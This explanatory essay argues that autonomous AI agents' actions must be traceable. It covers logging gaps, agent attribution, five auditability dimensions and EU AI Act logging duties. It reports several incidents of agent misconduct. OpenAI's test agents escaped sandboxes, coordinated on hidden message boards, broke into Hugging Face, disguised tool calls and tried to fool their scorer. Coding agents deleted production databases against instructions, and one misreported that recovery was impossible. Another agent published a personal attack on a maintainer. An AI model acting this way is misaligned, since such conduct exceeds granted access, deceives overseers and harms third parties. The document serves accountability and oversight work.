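# Why the actions of autonomous AI agents must now be traceable, and what that requires

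## What does it mean to trace an AI agent's action?

An AI agent is an AI model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so it can query a database, send a message, change a file or pay an invoice as well as write text. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards what the agent did, on whose authority, and who is responsible. Firms have long needed something like this for their staff and software. Agents make it harder because the model chooses the steps as it works, often with nobody watching.

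*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is an early statement of the problem. It assesses three ways to find out who uses agents, where, how and why: identifiers that mark a request as coming from an agent, monitoring during the run, and activity logs for investigators to read later. It presents these as options and does not press for immediate adoption. In 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-authored with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It lists accountability as one of five groups of risk because the architecture of an agent system can obscure what caused an action.

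### An email and the run behind it

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) uses the example of a company's agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. A day later, the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it shouldn't have.

The model in this example only takes in text and returns text, so it never accesses the customer database or the mail server directly. The harness, the program around the model, passes it input, carries out its requests and usually writes the record. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop from the code of Codex, OpenAI's open-source coding agent, whose basic design most popular agents share. To send the email, the harness first gives the model the employee's instruction and a list of the available tools. The model returns a tool call, a structured request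 that names a tool and its arguments, in this case a query for one customer's file. The harness runs the query, adds the result to the text and sends all of it back to the model. The model then returns a second tool call with a recipient and a message, and the harness sends the email. The run ends when the model returns an answer with no tool call in it. A single instruction can lead to dozens of these rounds.

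The company is the agent's operator, the person or organisation that runs it. A separate vendor probably hosts the model, in which case each round of the loop passes through the vendor's servers under the company's account.

### Whose agent was it, and what did it do?

The company's investigator knows whose agent sent the email and has to reconstruct what happened inside the run. Someone outside the company, who sees only the effect, may first have to find out whose agent it was. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) call this second problem agent attribution in *Who Owns This Agent?* and claim to be the first to define it as a separate security problem.

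In the email case attribution looks trivial, since the message presumably carries the company's address. But suppose the agent had written from a free webmail account, or had done its damage without writing to anyone. One of the examples in Chocron and colleagues is a badly configured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another firm's servers. That firm has the traffic in its logs and no link from the traffic to an account. The evidence exists, but several parties hold it in pieces:

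| Party | What it can hold | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, through the harness | The instruction, every tool call and result, any approval | Whatever the harness did not save |
| Model vendor | The text in and out of each model call, with time, session and account | Whether the email went out, and what the harness did between calls |
| Mail service and customer database | The requests that reached them, and the credential on each | The instruction, and the agent's other steps |
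| Recipient | The email and its time of arrival | The vendor, session and account behind it |

The vendor and the mail service are second writers, meaning parties outside the harness that keep their own records of the same run. A victim can see what the agent did but has no access to any records, while the vendor has records but can't see what happened to the victim. When an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct it. OpenAI separately noticed something odd in one of its own evaluations. Chocron and colleagues report that the attack was attributed only when the two investigations came together.

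They concede that human intruders leave the same gap, and that investigators can close it for a single incident with platform records and legal process, but they worry about the number of incidents. Their own remedy, a search of vendors' logs, assumes that the vendor keeps a log tied to accounts for some limited time, which may not be true. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that some cloud providers already sold language models to businesses with a promise of no logging. Google's version of the promise still meant keeping logs for 72 hours, but a complaint made a week after the incident would come too late for those. An operator that runs a model on its own hardware leaves no vendor log.

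Even a successful search identifies just an account. Only the operator's own records are likely to show why the agent sent that email and whether anyone had allowed it to.

### Where ordinary logs fall short

Suppose the investigator opens the company's standard application logs, which list events in time order, and finds two entries. The employee's account read a customer file at 14:02 and sent an email at 14:03.

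Nothing in those lines shows that an agent was involved. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that when an agent calls a service for a user, the log entry often looks exactly like the user's own action. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, make the same criticism of lending agents a person's credentials. Both work at Aurite AI, whose control system for agents the paper describes, so they have an interest in existing tools being inadequate, but on this point they are plainly right. A key that several agents share is only a little better, since it narrows the search to a group. The solution is a credential that names both the person and the agent, but Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), writing for the US standards institute NIST in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, were still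 asking the public how to tie an agent's act back to a human's authorization.

The two lines are also very short. That does little harm with ordinary software, because an engineer can read the source code and see what must have led to each entry. But an agent's code does not contain its decisions, because, as Oswal and Cadeddu observe, the model selects the action during the run and composes the parameters itself. Running the agent again will not reliably recover what the harness failed to capture. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that identical prompts may lead to different actions, because models are partly random and their surroundings change.

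Retries are also hard to trace. A person who is refused reads the error and stops, whereas an agent may try again, reword the request or look for another route. An agent in a retry loop could fill any table that stored one row per attempt, so Oswal and Cadeddu keep one row per kind of unrecognised action, and a separate ledger of authorisation decisions. From that table alone, an investigator would learn that the agent had attempted something unrecognised, but not what happened just before or after.

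An agent may start sub-agents for parts of a task, and these may last only seconds. Chan and colleagues pointed out that nobody had a method for determining when an agent had created one, and the Australian Signals Directorate still describes them as not always visible to operators. Knowing what agents pass to one another matters as much as knowing that they exist. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes runs in which one worker computes something useful but never passes it to the part that writes the conclusion, so the finding is lost. Similarly, a sub-agent might read the customer's file, notice a confidentiality flag and return only the address. The main agent's log would show nothing wrong. To find the fault, the investigator needs a trace, which links the events of one run and shows which step caused each event.

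Finally, the text the model worked from may no longer exist. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long run fills the window, the harness replaces the older history with something shorter, usually a summary, in a process called compaction. To test how much survives, Tirmazi and colleagues placed 15,000 items in the context of Anthropic's compaction service, told it they would later ask only whether a given item was on the list, and then asked. The error rate was close to that of random guessing. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) reports that a coding agent behaved differently after compaction removed one of its earlier decisions. Asking the agent the next day why it sent the email is therefore a poor way to find out.

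Compaction need not damage the record, though. Tirmazi and colleagues note that agents often store the full transcript even while the model works from the summary. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, describes a design that inserts markers where it shortens the context and leaves the raw events unchanged, so that anyone can replay the session. The markers matter because a full transcript might contain a warning about confidential data that was no longer in the model's context when it wrote the email. Without them, an investigator would wrongly conclude that the model still had the warning.

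Somebody has to decide what the record of an agent's actions must contain, rather than saving everything. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents' logs grow very large and that much of their content is repetitive, loosely structured or useless for oversight.

### Five dimensions of an auditable run

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor would have to give and ask what each part of it requires. They write the verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ): the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence. Each part corresponds to one dimension of auditability. Their fuller version of the email story shows why an auditor would want all five. A policy check blocked the agent's first email, so the agent changed the content and tried again, and a person approved the second attempt.

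Action recoverability concerns what happened. The story has four actions that matter to policy: the query, the blocked attempt, the approval and the final email. If the log holds only the query and the final email, its action coverage rate is 2/4, or 0.5. A second measure, record fidelity, is the average share of necessary fields kept for each logged action. Suppose the query needs four fields (caller, time, search terms and returned data) and the log kept only the first two, while the email's entry is complete. Fidelity is then the average of 0.5 and 1, or 0.75. A log that records only the name of each tool call has perfect coverage, but its fidelity is too low to reconstruct what happened.

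Lifecycle coverage is the extent to which the record shows the phases of a run, including retries, approvals and handoffs. If the record omits the blocked attempt and the approval, the auditor cannot tell whether an email was ordinary or an agent's second try at getting round a rule. Nian and colleagues measure the share of phases recorded and, separately, how much of the run the missing phases take up, since a missing phase might be one step or a thousand. They acknowledge that when a log shows no blocked attempt, there may have been none, or the harness may not have recorded it. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might settle this, but Nian and colleagues leave it as an open problem.

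Some of the context predates the run, including which version of the model was live, what standing instructions it had, and who approved its release. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, specify records of these facts and insist that they include approvals and waivers alongside the technical data. These records follow a model from training through deployment and monitoring, but they don't follow an agent from one tool call to the next, so the company in the example would also need a record of the agent's tool calls.

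Policy checkability means that the record contains enough information to decide mechanically whether the agent followed a rule. A check can show that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record is insufficient to decide.

Attributing responsibility for an action requires the delegation chain, the sequence in which authority passed from a person through one or more agents to the action. Suppose the employee instructed the main agent, which passed the job to a drafting sub-agent, which called the mail tool. A log that records only the sub-agent and the tool contains two of the chain's four links. The email then counts as unattributed on the strict measure in *Auditable Agents*, because the chain has to reach back to the person.

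A complete chain establishes who did what, but people can still disagree about who is to blame. In a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server because someone other than the owner asked it to. Those who might be at fault include that person, the agent, the developers who gave the agent unrestricted access to the machine, and the company that trained the model.

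Evidence integrity, the fifth dimension, concerns whether anyone could have changed the record afterwards. Nian and colleagues give four levels, which for the logged email mean the following:

- Level 0, none: someone with access to the database can rewrite the email's text in the log and leave no sign of it.
- Level 1, append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds them to each other.
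- Level 2, hash-chained: a digest links each entry to the next, so altering the email's entry breaks the links after it.
- Level 3, signed: digital signatures let an outsider, such as the recipient's lawyer, verify the entries without relying on the company's system.

The upper two levels make the record tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected. Signing the log after the complaint arrives would protect it only from then on. None of the levels verifies that an entry was true when the harness wrote it.

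The framework is more certain than the extent to which existing systems fall short on these dimensions. Nian and colleagues say that most deployed agents could not answer the email questions with confidence, citing a scan of six open-source projects that produced 617 security findings. The scan used their own tool, covered no commercial systems, and counted security flaws, which are at best a proxy for missing records. Nian and colleagues also have no formal proof that five dimensions are enough. The case for recording particular fields does not depend on the scan, because it follows from a short logical argument.

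### One missing field

The agent must get approval before using the email tool, but the company's log records only the tool's name, its arguments, the result and the time. An auditor who finds the 14:03 email in the log can't tell whether the agent followed the rule, because the entry would be the same whether or not a manager had approved the draft. More entries with the same four fields would not help.

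Nian and colleagues state this generally for what they call structural policies, which are rules that a machine can check from recorded fields. Let F be the set of fields needed to check a rule. Suppose an auditor pools all the fields they can recover about every step whose entry could bear on the rule. If any field in F is missing from that pool, the rule is undecidable from that record, because a verdict requires all of F. They say themselves that the result is not deep.

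Without the missing field, nobody can tell from the log whether any rule that depends on it was followed. This includes rules that payments over a certain sum need approval, that the approver must not be the requester, and that the approved text must match the text the agent sent. In the fuller story, a person did approve the email, so the company followed its own rule but cannot prove it from the log. Somebody may remember approving the email or find a chat message about it, but no analysis of the log can recover a field that the harness never captured.

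The approval can be recorded as a separate event instead of in the email's own entry, because the pool also covers approval steps, but that event must identify the call it approved. The proposition is also slightly too strong for compound rules. Its proof assumes that any verdict needs every field, which is true of the simple approval rule but not of every rule. If emails must be approved and must also stay inside the company, a log without approvals is still enough to prove a violation when the recipient's address is outside the company.

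Log designers should start with the rules and work back to the fields. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists fields that would cover most of the email case: the instruction behind the call, the authority in force, the tool's inputs and outputs, the delegation chain at that moment, the policy decision with its approval status, and the links between steps, which take the most resources to record and search. The approval field should also have an explicit value for "nobody approved this". Otherwise, as with the lifecycle ambiguity, a blank could mean either that nobody approved the call or that the approval status wasn't recorded.

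None of this can automatically settle the recipient's complaint. Whether an email disclosed something it should not have depends on its meaning, and Nian and colleagues limit their framework to structural rules. Someone at the company will have to compare the email with the customer's file, which is possible only if the record kept the email's text and the data the agent took from the file.

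## What did recent incidents show about missing records?

The investigator of the company's email knows where to look, because the agent ran on the company's own harness. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had no such starting point when agents broke into its systems in July 2026. It could follow their actions in detail but couldn't tell whose agents they were. Hugging Face and OpenAI, which operated the agents, didn't realise they were investigating the same event until a week after the intrusion ended.

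### Two halves of one investigation

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found an internal service where they could leave each other messages, got out to the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, entered parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

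Hugging Face's security monitoring uses language models to sort alerts, and staff noticed the intrusion because several alerts were connected. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the whole attack to an autonomous agent system. It also says the company didn't know which model was used, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

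By then Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events, and its own AI agents had turned them into a timeline in hours, a job that would usually take days. Staff first sent the logs to commercial models, but safety filters blocked the logs because they were full of real attack commands, so the company switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. Anyone who plans to have a hosted model read an agent's logs after an incident should check beforehand that its safety filters will allow this.

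Much of the evidence came from a machine that the agents had used as a base and that belonged to neither company. Hugging Face staff retrieved the agents' own logs from it while trying to stop the intrusion. Hugging Face used these logs to rebuild about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, then matched them with its platform logs. It later published a technical timeline of the actions, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. If the agents had wiped the machine, Hugging Face would have had only the traces on its own systems and a much less complete account.

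OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had exposed its data. It later showed outside reviewers more than a thousand transcripts, so it presumably already had text in which its agents discussed Hugging Face by name, but nobody at OpenAI had a reason to search for it yet.

OpenAI's investigation finally began with an alert about activity that the company says played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged odd requests involving identities and permissions inside OpenAI's research systems. Agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert, when they still had no sign of a link to Hugging Face.

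OpenAI's responders found the link on 20 July. They discovered Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had kept in an account on an outside storage service. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two during its own response. Hugging Face then reported that it had found the same storage account in its investigation, along with the hostname (the network name) of the OpenAI service through which the agents had escaped.

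A matching credential is weak evidence by itself that two intrusions are linked, because unrelated intruders can find the same leaked key, and these agents had collected several publicly exposed ones. But both companies also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's internal services, which is much harder to explain as coincidence. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

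OpenAI identified itself nine days after its agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's production systems and four days after the public disclosure. It began to look only about a day before it identified itself, and nearly all of the delay came before anyone compared information.

Hugging Face could have shortened it by publishing the hostname and the storage account on 16 July, if it had already found them, so that every company running agents could search its own records. The disclosure lists neither. A victim may reasonably withhold such details to avoid warning the attacker, but it could still share them in confidence with the few companies able to run agents on this scale.

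OpenAI would have benefited from an index of the outside organisations that each test run had reached or tried to reach, which staff could check whenever one of those organisations reported a breach. A plain network log would have been a poor substitute because the agents sent much of their traffic through other companies' services. The agents were also hard to tell apart because, until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the internal service.

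The identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed for agents' requests would probably not have helped here, because an agent using other people's keys to cheat on a test has no reason to identify its operator.

### How many agents, and why?

Even after the companies had established whose agents these were, they had no shared account of what the agents were trying to do. Hugging Face inferred from its logs that the intruder was trying to steal the test's solutions. Outside reviewers with access to OpenAI's transcripts concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they were less likely to have been looking for legitimate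 solutions.

The two accounts also differ on how many agents there were. Hugging Face's timeline mostly refers to "the agent", while Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. I doubt a victim's logs could settle either point. They contain requests and commands, and one agent making a thousand requests can look much like a hundred agents making ten each. Only OpenAI had the transcripts, which include the models' written reasoning and the messages they exchanged.

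Hugging Face, the victim, also still wanted the agents' traces, which were the other half of the record. On 27 July, six days after OpenAI had accepted responsibility, *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had publicly asked OpenAI to release them.

The reviewers had unusually good but limited access. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both of which study risks from AI. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and did not examine how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation. There was far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to go through it. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), those agents sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong.

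Some of the transcripts were also inaccurate. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their tool calls, always on a small scale and, as far as the researchers could tell, to deceive the automated scorer. OpenAI's report says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. These statements could both be true if they refer to different records, but neither document explains how to reconcile them.

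### The warnings OpenAI already had

According to OpenAI's own report, staff had seen parts of this behaviour for weeks, so it is hard to conclude that the company simply lacked logs.

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had taken the internal service offline, responders discovered that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the service and blocked the routes they knew about. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

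After the June alert, someone used the records to quickly and correctly identify the run behind the suspicious activity, so that part of the system worked by the definition of traceability used so far. The decision that followed was the failure. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

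The changes OpenAI announced are aimed at this gap as well as at the logs. OpenAI is extending automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning, tool calls and longer sequences of activity, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. Such monitoring had previously concentrated on coding agents used inside the company. OpenAI is also setting a minimum standard for monitoring identities, networks and administrative controls across its research systems, and adding sensors to the machines.

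A second set of changes concerns what people do with an alert:

- The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most serious alerts page somebody at any hour.
- If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, the company expects them to pause the activity.
- OpenAI is building tools to halt tests by workload, type of agent or task, and to end a test automatically when nobody responds.

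The second rule seems to me the most important because it requires a test to stop after an alert unless somebody can show that the alert was mistaken. In June, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but the company is testing the monitor against an incident it already understands, and a page helps only if the team responds well. The report doesn't include the number of false alarms the monitor produces, which will matter a lot to the people who have to pause their experiments for each one.

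### What outsiders found later

The search for earlier activity continued after OpenAI's report. In September, independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective reported that agents had used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board for about two months. Fortune (2026) describes more than 15,000 edits in which the agents shared ways to cheat, hack and hide from human monitors. Because a wiki's edits are public, they provided a separate record that OpenAI didn't control. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers soon found more such sites and that the agents are believed to be OpenAI's.

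RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, was another target. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident*, dates that attack to May. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网 (2026), in *再添新线索：OpenAI失控智能体5月就已劫持Hugging Face用户账户*, reports that people familiar with the matter said OpenAI's staff realised their own AI was responsible only after Nightingale had found the activity. If they are right, OpenAI learned what its agents had done from people who had no access to its logs.

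Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts from 13 May and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. CNA's *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) describes this as probing for vulnerabilities, nearly two months before the July breach. Researchers thought the agents were mapping the network, but found no evidence that they had got in.

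OpenAI replied that its August report had already disclosed the events of 13 May and that it had privately told Hugging Face about the related activity. The report's entry for that day describes an agent using one exposed user token to look for a file it needed, but not two accounts or a series of strange uploads. The investigation may have been incomplete, or OpenAI may have chosen to leave details out, and an outsider can't tell which. According to 凤凰网, 15 state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face incident, so it may still be possible to find out from the underlying records.

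Wiedermann-Moeller argues that OpenAI could have stopped the much larger July incident if it had noticed this behaviour in May. Neither side has found that the May probing was part of the July attack, but either way, a company that knew its agents were taking over strangers' accounts should have tightened its sandboxes. I am less sure that noticing would have been enough, because OpenAI did notice forbidden internet access in May and an attack on its own network in June, and the tests continued.

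### An operator nobody could find

OpenAI could at least be identified, because it was a large company investigating its own systems. The person behind an agent called MJ Rathbun was much harder to identify.

In February 2026, the agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it, and the agent published a blog post attacking him personally. Shambaugh described the incident on his own blog, starting with a post called *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Unlike Hugging Face, he didn't need to reconstruct what the agent had done, because its code, its comments and its attack on him were all public under a consistent name. But the name belonged to an account on GitHub, which hosts the project, and nothing public connected the account to a person.

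The operator contacted Shambaugh about a week after the attack but stayed anonymous. According to the operator, the agent ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several vendors, so that no single company saw everything it did. The operator also denied telling the agent to write the post.

The operator's denial is plausible, but anyone in that position would want to make it. The natural way to check it would be the harness's record of the instructions, which only the operator held. Anything the operator released later would be at the lowest of Nian and colleagues' integrity levels, because nobody else could tell whether it had been edited.

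The use of several vendors would have made it harder to reconstruct what happened, but would have been less of an obstacle to identifying who was responsible. To find the account, Shambaugh would have needed only one vendor whose model had handled the post and that had kept the text with a customer's name attached. A planted phrase that vendors could look for in their logs might have made such a search practical. Instead, attribution depended on a voluntary confession, and the person who confessed is still known only by a pseudonym.

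### When the operator is already known

Agents destroyed data at two small software projects. The operator was known in both cases, but the incidents show how little the surrounding systems record about an agent that has valid access.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a coding agent came across an access token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete the database and its backups in a single request to Railway, the company that hosted them. Railway's systems could record the token, the request and the time, but those records alone would make it look as if PocketOS had deleted its own data. As in the email example, such a record can't show that an agent was involved unless the token belongs only to the agent or the request includes a reference to the instruction behind it.

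The remaining details were in the coding tool's session history, which showed what the agent was supposed to be doing, where it found the token and what it wrote before the deletion. Crane also asked the agent to explain itself, and it produced something like a confession, listing the safety rules it had broken. Much of the attention to the case focused on this response.

I think the confession deserves less weight than it got. The session history was presumably still in the model's context, so the agent could repeat the steps it had taken, and a reader could check each step against the history. But the model wrote its reasons afterward, in answer to an angry question, and nothing shows that they influenced the decision to delete.

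The Replit case, from July 2025, shows that an agent's account can also be wrong about plain facts. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted a live database after he had told it to make no more changes, then told him that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back. He tried anyway, and it worked. Had he believed the agent, he might have given up on data that was still there. A list of available restore points, kept by the database service and visible to him, would have quickly shown him whether he could roll back.

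In both cases, it took almost no time to establish responsibility in the narrow sense. Blame was harder to assign. At PocketOS, it could fall on the founder who left a powerful token in a file, the maker of the coding tool, the vendor of the model, or the hosting company that let one request delete the backups too.

### Would better records have prevented the harm?

Even a perfect trace would not have prevented the deletions at PocketOS and Replit, because an agent can destroy a database faster than anybody can read a log. A token that couldn't delete production data would have prevented them, as would a required approval from a person. Records matter afterwards, for restoring the data and dividing the cost.

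Rathbun's case is closer to the middle. The post was public before Shambaugh could have traced anyone, but he could have asked a named operator to take it down and switch the agent off. It is also reasonable to guess that operators who expect to be identified will supervise their agents more carefully, but that can't be tested with a single anonymous case.

The Hugging Face intrusion is the only one of these cases where I can identify specific harm that faster tracing would probably have prevented, and OpenAI suffered that harm. If OpenAI had recognised its own agents on 17 July, when it wrote to Hugging Face as a customer, it would presumably have stopped the ExploitGym runs that day. It stopped them on 19 July instead, after agents had taken control of one of its machines and read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face would have gained less from learning the source two days earlier, because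 it had already closed the holes and replaced credentials, though it still lacked an explanation.

Preventing the break-in would have required action before 11 July. People who could have acted received the necessary records on 27 June. More logging would not have changed their decision not to pause the test, but a rule requiring them to pause it might have.

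## What must AI agents log under the EU AI Act?

The companies in these incidents mostly chose for themselves what to record about their agents. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) will limit that choice. It requires AI systems that it classifies as high-risk to log events automatically, and it requires the companies that sell and use those systems to keep the logs. But these duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, and the Act leaves the contents of the logs almost entirely open.

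The Act calls an agent's operator the "deployer". Most of the duties apply to the "provider", the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name.

### Which agents are high-risk?

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, so the existing rules for both apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the Act's definition of an AI system may not cover what agents do autonomously.

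The Act's definition of an AI system supports the Commission's position. It covers machine-based systems, with varying levels of autonomy, that infer from their input how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. A tool call that rejects an applicant or deletes a file seems to fit easily within this description of outputs.

The Act classifies an agent as high-risk based on its intended purpose, not on how autonomous it is or how much it can access. A system is high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, that needs an outside safety assessment.

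An agent that reads job applications, scores the candidates and emails the ones it rejects is high-risk, because Annex III lists systems for filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Systems that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task are exempt, but never if they profile people, which includes evaluating how well somebody is likely to perform at work. Scoring candidates is hard to describe as anything else, so a vendor probably couldn't claim the exemption by arguing that scoring only prepares a recruiter's decision.

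Annex III does not list coding agents, so they are not high-risk under the Act, even if they hold credentials that could wipe out a company's data. The Act's logging duty would therefore not have covered the agents that deleted the databases at PocketOS and Replit. A coding agent would be high-risk if its provider intended it to serve as a safety component in, for example, the operation of an electricity network. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, keeps this exception narrow by specifying that a system that only assists users or automates work has no safety function.

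A general-purpose agent can become a high-risk system. If a personnel department tells its office agent to sort job applications, the company has changed the agent's intended purpose, and under Article 25 the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must then make sure the system can log what Article 12 requires, even if another company wrote and controls the harness.

### What does Article 12 require?

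The basic rule is that a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. Instead of listing the events, Article 12 names three purposes that the logs must support. For the screening agent, they might mean the following:

- Finding situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have changed substantially. An example is a jump in rejections of older applicants after the provider switches to a new model.
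- Helping the provider monitor the system after sale, for instance by comparing error rates across the employers that use it.
- Helping the employer monitor the system in use, so that recruiters notice if the agent has been skipping every CV in a certain file format.

The Act requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". The AAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, confirms that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, so someone has to decide which fields the logs should contain.

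Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Their logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article has no equivalent list for hiring systems.

Article 12 requires less than many vendors' pages suggest. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12*, for example, presents hash chains, digital signatures and immutable traces of every inference step as its product's answer to the Article. These features may be useful, but the Article doesn't require any of them.

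The Act has no rule requiring logs to be tamper-evident. The closest provision is Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. That may cover an intruder who interferes with the agent, but it doesn't clearly cover an employer who edits its own log after a complaint. Article 12's wording doesn't exclude even Level 0 on the scale from Nian and colleagues, which is a log that its owner can rewrite without leaving a trace.

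The Act does not require anyone to store a model's written reasoning. Article 86 gives people significantly affected by a high-risk system a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. For a hiring decision, an employer could base this explanation on the selection criteria, the application and the score. These would probably explain the decision better than the model's own reasoning, because agents' accounts of themselves have been unreliable.

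Article 12 concerns the functioning of the system. Its most serious omission, for an agent, is that it doesn't require the log to show who gave the agent its instruction or how that authority passed through any sub-agents. A provider might still need to log some of this to serve the three purposes, because a recruiter can't monitor the agent properly without knowing which rejections a person reviewed. A careful designer who chooses fields based on those purposes will produce a much fuller log than the text explicitly requires, but two competent designers could easily choose different fields.

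The Act also leaves a small gap, because Article 12 requires only that the system be able to log, and the duties to keep logs apply only to logs the system generates. An employer that switches logging off would probably breach Article 26, which requires it to follow the provider's instructions for use, so the provider should include an instruction to leave logging on. The instructions must already describe, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

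### Who keeps the logs, and who can see them?

Articles 19 and 26(6) give the provider and the operator nearly identical duties. Each must keep the automatically generated logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". They must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

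If the screening agent runs on the provider's servers, the provider holds most of the logs, and the employer may have only a list of scores and emails. If the employer runs the software itself, the provider may hold nothing. Both arrangements are legal, but the employer should find out which one applies before signing a contract. The model vendor is often a separate company, in which case Article 19 doesn't require it to keep logs of the agent's calls. The agent's provider has to secure whatever it needs from the vendor by written agreement.

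Under Article 21, a provider that receives a reasoned request from a competent authority must hand over the documentation showing that the system complies and give access to the logs under the provider's control. The Article covers only providers, but operators have a general duty to cooperate with the authorities, which could require them to share logs the provider doesn't control.

The authority will usually be a national one. But under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, alone supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's maker. If OpenAI sold a screening agent, the AI Office would generally supervise OpenAI, while a national authority would still supervise an employer using the agent. If a small software firm built the agent on OpenAI's model,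 a national authority would supervise that firm.

### Monitoring and incidents after the sale

Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing data on how the system performs once customers are using it. Where relevant, this includes its interaction with other AI systems, which could be important for agents that pass work to each other. The Commission was going to impose a template for the monitoring plan, but the amendment replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

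Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they occurred. The definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper adds that industry has criticised many of these terms as vague.

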